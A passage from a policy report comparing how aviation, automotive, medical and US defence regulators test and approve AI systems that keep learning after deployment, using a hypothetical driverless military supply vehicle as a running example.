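If a system changes every few seconds, nobody can follow a rule that requires testing every change before use, so in practice the rule forbids the learning. The FAA's roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and does not formally ban such learning. But it gives methods for learning AI a lower priority, and the FAA said in 2024 that they would probably remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought that agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. Until there is an accepted method for learning AI, manufacturers have no clear way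 to get approval for it.

The FAA requires evidence for each change before release, but it is more flexible about how much evidence each change needs. It wants methods for checking a revision to be "sufficient and proportional", and it warns that undue burdens raise costs and stop people from gaining experience with low-risk uses. It would like companies to gain that experience in experimental aircraft and small drones before they put AI into scheduled passenger flights.

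### What Europe proposes

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA says that for now "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Learning should happen offline, and makers should introduce new models through controlled, documented changes. They must also monitor each system in service for falling performance and new risks.

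120magl reports that the article on scope excludes systems that learn online and any whose failure could be catastrophic. This exclusion doesn't by itself prohibit them, because other rules might still allow them. EASA's own statement is clearer on this point, and it presents the restriction as an initial boundary that EASA could move later.

The proposal is not yet law. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

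EASA may also reject a model for the most critical jobs even if the model does not learn in service and has passed its tests. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. In guidance from March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only below level B. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

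In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. A system can learn by trial and error in a simulator, after which engineers freeze the result and test it like any other model, so adding reinforcement learning to the guidance does not amount to permitting learning in flight.

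In a September 2026 paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking all applicants, even those with frozen models, how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems should meet the same certification standards as any other system in civil aviation. It added that calling a system "AI" does not justify controlling or understanding it less.

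### The joint industry standard

Regulators usually need an agreed technical method for showing that a product meets their rules. For machine learning in aviation, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is due to provide that method. The two bodies have worked on the subject together since 2019. According to their presentation of the draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only "non-adaptive" models trained by supervised learning. The committee describes preventing online learning as one way to limit risk. The committee also excludes any use above level C, much as EASA does.

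The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, whose qualification depends only on whether it is correct. This does not account for a model that was once correct but has since adjusted itself.

The work has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

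The discussion so far covers changes to the model but does not settle how to treat stored memory. The FAA's distinction depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in operation. A drone whose growing memory alters its routes therefore looks more like learning AI, even if its parameters never change. A company that freezes the model but lets its memory keep changing would comply with the wording of a ban on online learning but miss much of its purpose.

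Civil aviation shows that a demanding approval process can coexist with a large and innovative industry. Its safety record is excellent, but airlines achieved it with systems that hardly ever learned in service, so it is not evidence of what would have happened if they had. It is harder to say whether such a process would suit a force whose opponents keep changing their methods.

### Updates to cars

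UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, has been in force since January 2021 and binds the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. It requires a manufacturer to have a process for managing updates and to assess, before releasing one, whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension of the approval or a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates without further approval.

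UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in the same month, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on certain roads. If the system's software can receive updates, the manufacturer must also comply with Regulation No. 156.

These rules work well for offline retraining but badly for dynamic learning. A retrained model sent to a million cars is an ordinary update, with a version that the manufacturer can identify and assess. Regulation No. 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. When a car adjusts its own parameters on the road, it receives no package, and nobody assesses the change beforehand. The rules are less explicit than EASA's position, but a manufacturer would struggle to explain how a car that changes its own driving model still matches the approved type.

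Under the UN procedure, too, the manufacturer first decides whether an update affects the approval. Authorities audit the manufacturer's process, which must be recertified every three years, but they do not examine each update that the manufacturer considers harmless. With MCAS, an interested party judged the size of the change, and the same problem could therefore arise here.

| Text | Learning in service | Offline retraining | Status in late 2026 |
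|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Research topic with lower priority; no accepted method | Allowed, with safety assurance for each version | Plan from July 2024, not a regulation |
| EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Not permitted for now | Allowed through controlled, documented changes | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Outside the first edition | Covered for supervised learning up to level C | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
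| UN Regulation No. 156 | No specific procedure | New approval if the update affects approved systems | In force since January 2021 |

### Does freezing a system keep it safe?

Switching off a system's learning does not stop drift, because the world around the system still changes. It also leaves the system unable to adjust on its own.

An enemy can also exploit a fixed system's predictability. If a driverless vehicle always turns left when something blocks the road, the enemy only has to block the road and wait on the left.

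People who favour testing first reply that scheduled retraining deals with both problems. If engineers release a tested new version every month, say, the system keeps up with changing conditions, and an enemy who has studied the old version has to start again. Vehicles in the field still run only versions that have been tested.

Retraining on a schedule works if each update is ready before conditions change again. Suppose an enemy introduces new decoys every 30 days, and engineers need ten days to gather examples, retrain the model and test it. The system will be up to date for 20 days out of every 30. If the work takes 45 days, each release will arrive after the enemy has replaced the decoys it was meant to recognise. For an airliner's runway camera, a delay of 45 days might hardly matter.

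A frozen vehicle can be less predictable without retraining if it chooses at random among several routes, all of which testers can check in advance. This helps against an ambush but not against a weakness that every choice shares. If the vehicle cannot detect a certain kind of camouflage net, it will miss the net on every route until engineers retrain the model.

Learning in service may fix such a weakness sooner, but it also lets an enemy train the vehicle to behave badly. For example, an enemy could stage harmless encounters with a certain kind of truck until the vehicle stops treating it as a threat. Offline retraining gives engineers a chance to notice the unusual examples before the vehicle learns from them.

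## The case for fielding quickly and testing in use

While testers check a new version, people keep using the old one, which has faults too. Supporters of fast release would therefore field a system after a basic set of tests, watch how it performs, and correct it every few days or weeks. The leaders of the US Department of Defense now favour this kind of speed and have changed several policies since May 2025 to achieve it.

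### The argument for early release

The case for fielding quickly is based on the premise that the enemy changes its methods within weeks. By the time a three-month trial ends, testers may have shown only that the system works against equipment the enemy has stopped using.

Supporters add that no test range can reproduce a war. In webinar slides on testing AI, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, calls comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Another month of trials would cover only a few more of the billions of possible conditions, though it can still be useful because testers choose their cases and can start with crowds, ice and a dead radio link. CSIAC does not conclude that people should test less, and it expects evaluators to go beyond the conditions they have tried and describe what an AI system can do, where its limits are and what risks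 it carries.

Delaying a release can also cause losses. Suppose an army loses two vehicles a week with its old software and would lose one a week with a new version that still has some faults. Finding and fixing those faults would take eight more weeks. If the army holds the new version back until then, it loses eight more vehicles than if it had released the version at once and run the same tests during use. But if it would lose three vehicles a week with the unfixed version, holding it back saves eight. Early release therefore requires at least enough testing to show that the new version is better than the old one.

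Real use also produces far more data than a trial. Two vehicles that drive ten hours a day in a trial collect 600 hours in a 30-day month. At the same rate, a fleet of 500 collects 5,000 hours in a day, on the terrain and against the enemy it was fielded for. But the data have gaps. A vehicle that the enemy destroys may send back no recording, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Nobody on patrol repeats a river crossing with the old software to compare the two versions. When a vehicle does not take a track, often nobody is available to check whether the track was safe.

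Supporters therefore conclude that armed forces should release systems early and correct them often. The harm from an undiscovered fault then depends on how many vehicles have the new version. If a fault causes one failure in every 500 hours of driving, and a thousand vehicles that each drive ten hours a day receive the version at once, about 20 will fail on the first day. If only ten receive it, the first failure will come after about five days on average, and engineers can withdraw the version before many more occur. However, the other 990 crews will wait longer for an improvement, and ten vehicles in a forest will not reveal a fault that appears only in a desert.

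The case for early release is weaker for vehicles that learn in service, because it relies on people to notice a fault, judge it and check the correction. A vehicle that adjusts itself on patrol gets its correction without waiting for a release, but it skips those steps, and the correction may itself be a fault, as with the vehicle that avoided brown ground. Fast updates also make learning in service less necessary. If engineers can deliver a checked fix in three days, a vehicle gains only three days by working out its own.

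### Testing as a continuum

A more moderate version of this view keeps the testers but changes when and how they work. The Department of Defense calls this "developmental Test and Evaluation as a Continuum". Testers join at the earliest design stage, supply results whenever someone has to make a decision, and keep testing after the system is fielded. Its *Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment* page extends this approach to "learning systems" that continue to evolve after fielding.

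The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) gives the most detailed instructions. DevSecOps is a way of making software in which developers, security specialists and the people who run the software work together throughout. The department wants an integrated test team to help decide what the first usable version must do and which testable criteria it must meet before fielding. Before each short round of work, testers and managers agree on what counts as "done". The maker's testers, developmental testers and operational testers all have access to the test data and reuse one another's results where possible.

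Suppose a crew reports that its driverless vehicle refuses to cross a dry riverbed. With continuous testing, the correction might go like this:

1. The crew's report and the vehicle's recording go into a store that developers and testers can both search.
2. A tester writes a new test, with bare brown ground and no obstacle, and confirms that the current version fails it.
3. Engineers retrain the model away from the field and submit a new version.
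4. A server automatically runs the new test and the whole library of older ones, to see whether the vehicle still stops for pedestrians and still fords streams.
5. If the version passes, testers try it in simulators and on a few real vehicles before the rest of the fleet receives it.
6. The vehicles keep reporting, and the new test stays in the library to catch the same fault if it returns.

The test library improves with every reported fault, which is the method's main attraction. The main limit is that a server can repeat only what engineers can automate. A server can check thousands of simulated braking distances overnight, but it cannot show how a tired crew will cope with the vehicle at night. Automated tests can therefore replace much of the routine repetition in developmental testing but little of an operational test.

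Post-acceptance testing is fairly simple for a fleet that runs one fixed version, because testers can watch field reports and rerun the test library when conditions change. A fleet that learns in service needs much more work. If the library takes six hours of computing per model, a full check of 200 vehicles takes six hours when they all run the same version, but 1,200 hours when each has learned different things, and testers have to collect 200 copies first. They could check a sample each week, but a sample can miss a vehicle that has learned something dangerous.

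In its autonomous systems guidebook, the Department of Defense justifies faster cycles with the example of a commander who must suddenly change tactics because the threat has changed or some friendly forces are no longer available. Users might then send feedback directly to vendors and programme managers, who would supply a quick software fix. This would save time, but the department names no tester in the process, so a vendor could end up judging whether its own fix works.

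The department also concedes that continuous testing will probably be a "major paradigm shift" for its test organisations and a significant challenge to carry out. The work becomes harder when updates affect safety or security, and when testers have to rely on complex simulations to understand the system. The department warns that if testers cannot produce good data before deployment, the risk that an updated system is ineffective or untrustworthy shifts to the end user.

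Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department describes a shift in the opposite direction, in which responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts without human control. Together, the two statements imply that a soldier who receives an autonomous vehicle early bears more of the risk from its faults than a soldier with a well-tested one, and has less control over it than over an ordinary truck.

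### How far US policy has moved

Three of the following measures come from the Secretary of Defense or the department's chief information officer, one from the president, and one from the department without a published order. None sets rules specifically for systems that learn in service.

| Date | Measure | Effect on testing | Bearing on systems that learn in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Order shrinking the operational test office | Fewer people to oversee tests | Indirect: the office decides what testing their changes need |
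| January 2026 | Defence AI strategy | Faster release; a board can waive some test rules | Indirect: it deals with new versions from AI companies |
| June 2026 | Presidential memorandum on military AI | New standard test methods; approval before companies alter models | Unclear: the approval rule is about companies' changes |
| July 2026 | Removal of public test reports | Tests continue, but the public loses easy access to results | The same as for other systems |
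| September 2026 | Procedures for "Accelerated Mission Software" | Review of AI-written code; monitoring of AI in operation | Monitoring applies; code review mostly does not |

#### The operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for new contractors after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of new systems. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

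Sources agree on the cut to 30 civilian posts but not on how many there were before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's figure of 82 civilians. A table of posts by area in GAO's report adds up to 89. The same table shows a partial recovery, to 45 posts by January 2026.

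The claimed saving of $300 million is hard to check. Even if the office lost 96 posts, that would be about $3.1 million per post, far more than a salary, so most of the money would have to come from contracts and other spending. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter of 12 August that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

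The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Breaking Defense reports that the reasons for removal included cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons lost oversight they needed.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that ending the support contract had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data. Continuous testing depends on shared data, so this part of the order damaged the approach that might have made up for a smaller staff. GAO has since asked whether the department needs its own store of test data.

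Although the order contains nothing about AI or learning, it matters for systems that learn because this office decides how much testing a changed weapon needs. A weapon that changes every day will need such decisions more often than one updated twice a year.

#### The AI strategy and its power to waive tests

In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding that the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

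The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes. But the department itself wrote Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09, and on a literal reading the board could waive test requirements in either. The strategy sets no criteria for granting waivers and does not require the board to publish the waivers it grants. The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose staff wrote the guidebook on testing autonomous systems, so it should at least have access to people who understand the purpose of testing.

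Hegseth also wants the department to be able to deploy the leading AI companies' newest models within 30 days of their public release. Planners and analysts might use these models, and each one is a fixed version that testers can evaluate. But installation, security checks and any military tests must all fit within the 30 days. If a problem appears on day 25, the target gives officials a reason to deploy the model anyway.

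The 30-day target is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which the department's test officials had cited in their guidebook four months earlier. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but not of the faults users find after release. A project could therefore rank well by releasing poor updates quickly. Measuring effects on missions might expose this if someone compares each update's results with those of the previous version.

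In the strategy, Hegseth wants operators to test new systems in use through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. He does not discuss models that change themselves. In a speech quoted on Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* page, he said that barriers in testing and other areas were "now treated as operational risks". It is reasonable to make officials count the harm that delay does, as long as they still count the harm that testing prevents.

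#### The president's memorandum

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, speeds up the use of AI and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also adds some controls. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to develop standard methods for testing AI, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The president also ordered an AI test range and an update of Directive 3000.09, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The update could settle whether a weapon that has learned something new may keep operating during a review.

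One provision runs against the general push for speed. Chen (2026) reports in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* that companies need prior approval to alter AI models the military is using. The government can then test an update before it takes effect, although officials can also approve an update without testing it. The rule covers changes that companies make, so it is unclear how it would apply to a vehicle that adjusts its own model on patrol. Officials could treat the vehicle's delivery as approval of everything it later learns, or they could require the company to switch the learning off.

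#### Accelerated Mission Software

The department's procedures for "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, add safeguards for using AI in software development. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Teams also have to record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software.

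These rules suit ordinary updates, in which somebody reviews code before adding it to a program. Learning in service usually doesn't change the code, so a code reviewer would find nothing new. One could argue that a learned change in braking is also an "AI-generated change" to a safety-critical function and needs a person's approval, but the procedures seem to be written for software developers. Another provision fits learning systems better. The owners of any AI-enabled capability must verify that it performs well enough before deploying it, then monitor its performance continuously while it operates. With the right measures, they could notice both drift and a harmful learned habit.

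The pressure to field autonomous systems is likely to grow. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November 2026 sets October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The command's mission is to work with industry to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly. Vincent lists deadlines for a commander, career fields, guidance to the forces and talks with Congress, but none for testing.

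### The end of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The official page now requires a military access card. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

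The worry is plausible, since AI can combine facts from thousands of pages faster than any team of analysts. But it is a weak reason to remove old reports that any foreign government could have copied years ago. POGO found that many of the files were still available at their direct addresses, and it republished them. The argument for withholding future reports is stronger, but Congress requires the office to produce an unclassified annual report that needs no special protection, and another law requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

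Loss of access makes it harder for people outside the department to check whether early release works, though testers can still find faults and tell commanders about them. If a driverless vehicle entered service with twelve known faults, annual reports could show whether engineers had fixed ten of them a year later or only two. An advocate of fast correction should want to publish that number, perhaps without the technical details that would help an enemy.

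### What critics fear and how officials reply

Much of the criticism concerns testers' independence. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that the military personnel who carry out the tests answer to their own service, whose leaders have reasons to want a weapon fielded quickly. The operational test office is supposed to counterbalance this, but the reorganisation removed its senior civilian deputies. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes GAO as saying that the deputies' rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

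Some programmes may also escape scrutiny by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined path for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff of the test office told GAO that the armed forces could use this path to avoid certain tests. In February 2026, 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list. This shows an opportunity to avoid testing, but it does not prove that anyone has done so, and some of the remaining efforts may be small or low-risk.

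*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who alleged that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had helped to trigger the cuts. Hegseth's order gives only efficiency and redundancy as reasons.

Critics also expect more faults to go unreported. Staff of the test office told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A crew can work around a fault it knows about, for example by stopping its vehicle at dusk if the vehicle does not see wires then. Fast correction also depends on records, because engineers cannot fix a fault that nobody has written down. These fears come from people whose office lost most of its staff, though, and GAO does not name a weapon that has already reached troops with such a fault because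 of the cuts.

The oldest complaint about early release is that it turns soldiers into test subjects. Congress created the military testing office in 1983 partly because of the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. According to Responsible Statecraft, the problems with the rifle and its ammunition were known but left unresolved in the rush to equip the troops. A phone owner who tries unfinished software has usually agreed to do so and can go back to the old version. A soldier under orders may have neither choice, and civilians near the vehicle have even less say. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* also predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cuts to the office save, though nobody can check this yet.

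Officials reply that the office keeps the functions required by law and has cut only the others. To the complaint that soldiers become test subjects without their consent, they can also answer that soldiers who wait for a better system are exposed to the faults of the old one without their consent too. This is a good argument when the old system is failing, but it does not justify withholding known faults from the people who use the new one.

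The test office's remaining leaders say they are changing how they test, not retreating from testing. In March 2026 its technical director, Daria Stafford, led a panel at ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum* on how testing could move from a late "final gate" to a continuous source of learning. According to the programme, it is difficult to build digital tests that include typical users and realistic combat.

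The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. Warren and Norcross also favour rapid, repeated testing, and they cite GAO's advice to involve testers early. They complain that by August 2026 the department had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report on its test policies. The department has so far done more to field systems quickly than to test them in use. Testing in use requires people who read the reports from the field, data they can access, and the authority to withdraw a bad version.

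## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

A maker often knows before delivering a system what it will later want to change. It may expect to retrain the model on new data, fit a newer camera or adjust how the system weighs one danger against another. On the third view, officials approve such changes and the tests for each in advance, and only changes outside the agreed limits need a full review.

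Suppose a full review takes 60 days of work and a maker plans twelve updates a year. Reviewing each one would take 720 days. If officials instead spend 90 days on a plan that covers ten of the updates, two days checking each of those ten, and 60 days fully reviewing each of the other two, the total falls to 90 + 20 + 120 = 230 days. The saving is worthwhile only if changes within the plan's limits turn out to be as harmless as the officials expected.

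### Change plans for medical devices

US medical regulators have developed this idea in the most detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a company makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It removes the need for a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised with the device. The law is not limited to AI, and King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* mentions an August 2024 draft on plans for other devices.

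The agency explained what it expects for AI in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is advice and does not bind companies. It issued a newer version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). That version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

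- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol gives the methods for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and delivering the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, and of all the changes together.

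The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test. A company might plan to retrain its model on data from more patients of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a group of patients for whom it lacked data. The device must keep its original intended use, so software approved to examine skin could not be changed to examine lungs.

Under the protocol, the company must keep its test data away from the model's developers. If it uses the data repeatedly, it must also explain how it will stop the developers from learning too much about them. It compares each new version with the original device and the previous version. If the new version misses a pass mark, the company records the failure and does not release the change unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan and test again.

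In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The company's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects real instability about as well as the original did, within a stated margin. If a retrained model meets both conditions, the company can release it to hospitals without a new application. In another version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company would like to advertise this, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company has to submit a new application.

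The model that predicts instability might save more lives than the one the company planned. It still could not reach patients quickly under a change plan, because nobody agreed in advance how to show that its predictions were good. The same would be true of a vehicle that learned something useful its makers had not imagined.

### Devices that update themselves

A plan may also cover dynamic learning. The FDA's guidance covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". The company must state which kind it intends and how often changes will occur, which may range from once a year to continuously. It must also explain whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient.

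For automatic changes, the agency suggests setting "guardrails" on what the software may alter. It says only that it will consider such plans, and it advises companies to discuss them before applying. This is still more open than EASA's position, which rules out learning in operation for now.

The rest of the guidance fits automatic learning less easily, because most of the protocol describes testing a finished version before release. A device that adjusted itself after every patient would have to run the tests itself, using protected data that it had never learned from. If it adapted to one hospital, the test data would ideally include that hospital's patients, and a small hospital might need many months to collect enough data.

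### Europe's rule for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that help employers choose staff. The maker of such a system must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in service, a change does not count as substantial if the maker predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

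Article 43(4) therefore mentions continued learning directly, while section 515C covers it only as one kind of change. But the European rule involves less outside review. The FDA must authorise a company's plan, whereas the makers of many high-risk systems in Europe may assess their own conformity. Makers must document how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes, but the Act, unlike the FDA, does not require them to compare it with both the original and the previous version.

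Under Article 15, makers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape what the system learns next. This requirement is relevant to self-reinforcing habits such as avoiding brown ground.

Defence ministries can borrow the idea but do not have to follow the rule, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As adopted, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk systems, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so makers need to check the amended timetable.

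### Approving one task at a time

Task-based certification is the closest thing to a change plan in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems. Testers approve a system for particular tasks in its intended environment, then approve it for more as it improves. They split complicated tasks into smaller ones, measure accuracy, speed and safety on each, and withhold approval where the evidence is too weak.

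A driverless vehicle might have separate certificates for gravel roads by day, gravel roads by night, and shallow streams. If engineers retrain it to cross streams better, testers can repeat the full stream test and run shorter checks on the roads. These checks are still necessary because retraining for one task can worsen performance on another. The department warns that realistic scenarios are expensive to build and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective.

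Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, developed the comparison with people much further in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They proposed that the armed forces license such systems as governments license drivers. A driver's licence covers certain vehicles and uses. It shows that an authority has enough evidence to let the holder drive, though not proof that the holder will never crash. A machine's licence would likewise name its missions, its surroundings and how people will use it.

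Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its first licence might therefore cover only light winds over flat land. Later ones could allow strong winds or obstacles, but not both, until there was enough evidence for general use. Meanwhile, the armed forces could use the drone in calm weather and collect data towards the next licence.

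To judge the drone or any other system, testers would write what Tate and colleagues call normative oracles. Each consists of a standard for good behaviour, a way to compare the system's behaviour with it, and a score. Testers do not need to know the right decision beforehand to write an oracle. For example, they can easily see that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a good path over it is difficult.

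This helps with learning, because the same oracle can score a vehicle before and after it changes. Under the proposal, testers would repeat their dependability tests at intervals, after particular events, or both, and then issue a new licence. The new licence might cover more missions than the old one, or different ones. If it covered fewer, the owners might be able to reset the system to its state when it entered service. A growing gap between the oracles' standards and the system's decisions could lead to a recall.

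The comparison with drivers has a weakness. Governments let people keep learning without renewing their licences because they have long experience of how human driving changes. A person who gets better at parking seldom forgets how to stop for a pedestrian, but a machine-learning model might, so its licence needs to be renewed more often and each renewal has to cover more skills.

The group did not present its scheme as ready for use. It wrote that existing methods were not sufficient for fielding autonomous systems that learn, and that researchers had little practical help with combining the licences of separate parts into one for a whole system. It also warned of "double effort" when requirements change during development, since engineers have to make the change and then license the result again. Ten years later, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white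 paper from the German research institute fortiss, still list incremental certification among the things Europe should demonstrate between 2027 and 2029. They want it because armed forces buy equipment over decades but may need to change its software and AI models within days or hours.

### Separating critical code from the rest

Code isolation defines permitted changes by the part of the software they affect, so that changes outside the critical parts need only a short test. The Department of Defense counts code as critical if safety, security or the mission depends on it, and wants engineers to develop such code in a separate environment. Designers have to plan for the isolation early and accept higher initial costs.

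On a supply vehicle, engineers could change the fuel log or the colours of the map display after a brief test, provided that neither can interfere with the brakes. A brief test would not be enough for most of the components worth improving through experience. Route choice, for example, is critical to the mission, so a learned change to it would still need thorough testing even with code isolation. Isolation therefore saves more effort on ordinary updates than on dynamic learning, but the time saved could go towards testing what the vehicle has learned.

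### Finding the claims that a change disturbs

Testers can use an assurance case to see which parts of an earlier approval need new evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. The argument gives the reasons why a result from a test range should hold in the field.

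Suppose the case for a supply vehicle rests on five claims, and the vehicle has learned to penalise brown ground more heavily when it compares routes. Its ability to recognise obstacles has not changed.

| Claim | Main evidence | Effect of the learned change |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects people and obstacles | Camera tests | None directly |
| It stops in time | Braking tests, mostly on dirt tracks at low speed | It may now drive more on paved roads, and faster |
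| It chooses routes that it can complete | Simulated and real journeys | Needs new evidence |
| Its routes are hard for an enemy to predict | Exercises against a mock enemy | Needs new evidence |
| The crew can stop it by radio | Radio tests along the usual routes | New routes may have worse reception |

Testers who looked only at a list of altered components might conclude that only route choice needs testing. They can also use the assurance case to find a problem with the braking evidence, because testers gathered it assuming the vehicle would mostly drive slowly on dirt. They will notice this only if somebody wrote the assumption down. The Department of Defense recommends recording possible "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim, along with the answer to each. "The vehicle starts to use fast roads" would be a useful defeater for the claim about braking.

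Keeping such a case up to date takes a lot of work, and the department admits that it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument justifies. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence about AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work can also go out of date without any announced change. When nobody can produce the evidence for a claim, they suggest making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and stating when the approval expires. For the supply vehicle, a named officer might accept the uncertainty about radio reception until the end of the month, and the crew would have to test the new routes by then.

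### A change plan for the vehicle that avoided brown ground

The following plan, in which all figures are illustrative, shows how these ideas could work together. For each route, the vehicle multiplies the length of each stretch by a penalty for its surface and adds up the results. It takes the route with the lowest total. The approved penalties are 1 for paved road and 1.1 for bare brown ground.

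| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The vehicle may adjust the penalties for eight kinds of surface, keeping each between 1 and 1.5. Obstacle detection, braking and all other functions stay fixed. |
| Small changes | A penalty within 0.1 of its approved value takes effect at once, and the vehicle logs it. |
| Larger changes | A server at the base first replays 1,000 stored journeys and runs 40 simulated cases that separate colour from obstacle. |
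| Pass marks | No more than 50 of the journeys may move onto a paved road, compared with the approved version. The vehicle may not get stuck more often than the approved version or the last one. |
| Full retest | Testers start again if a penalty reaches 1.5, anything outside the list changes, the vehicle moves to a new region, or twelve months pass. |
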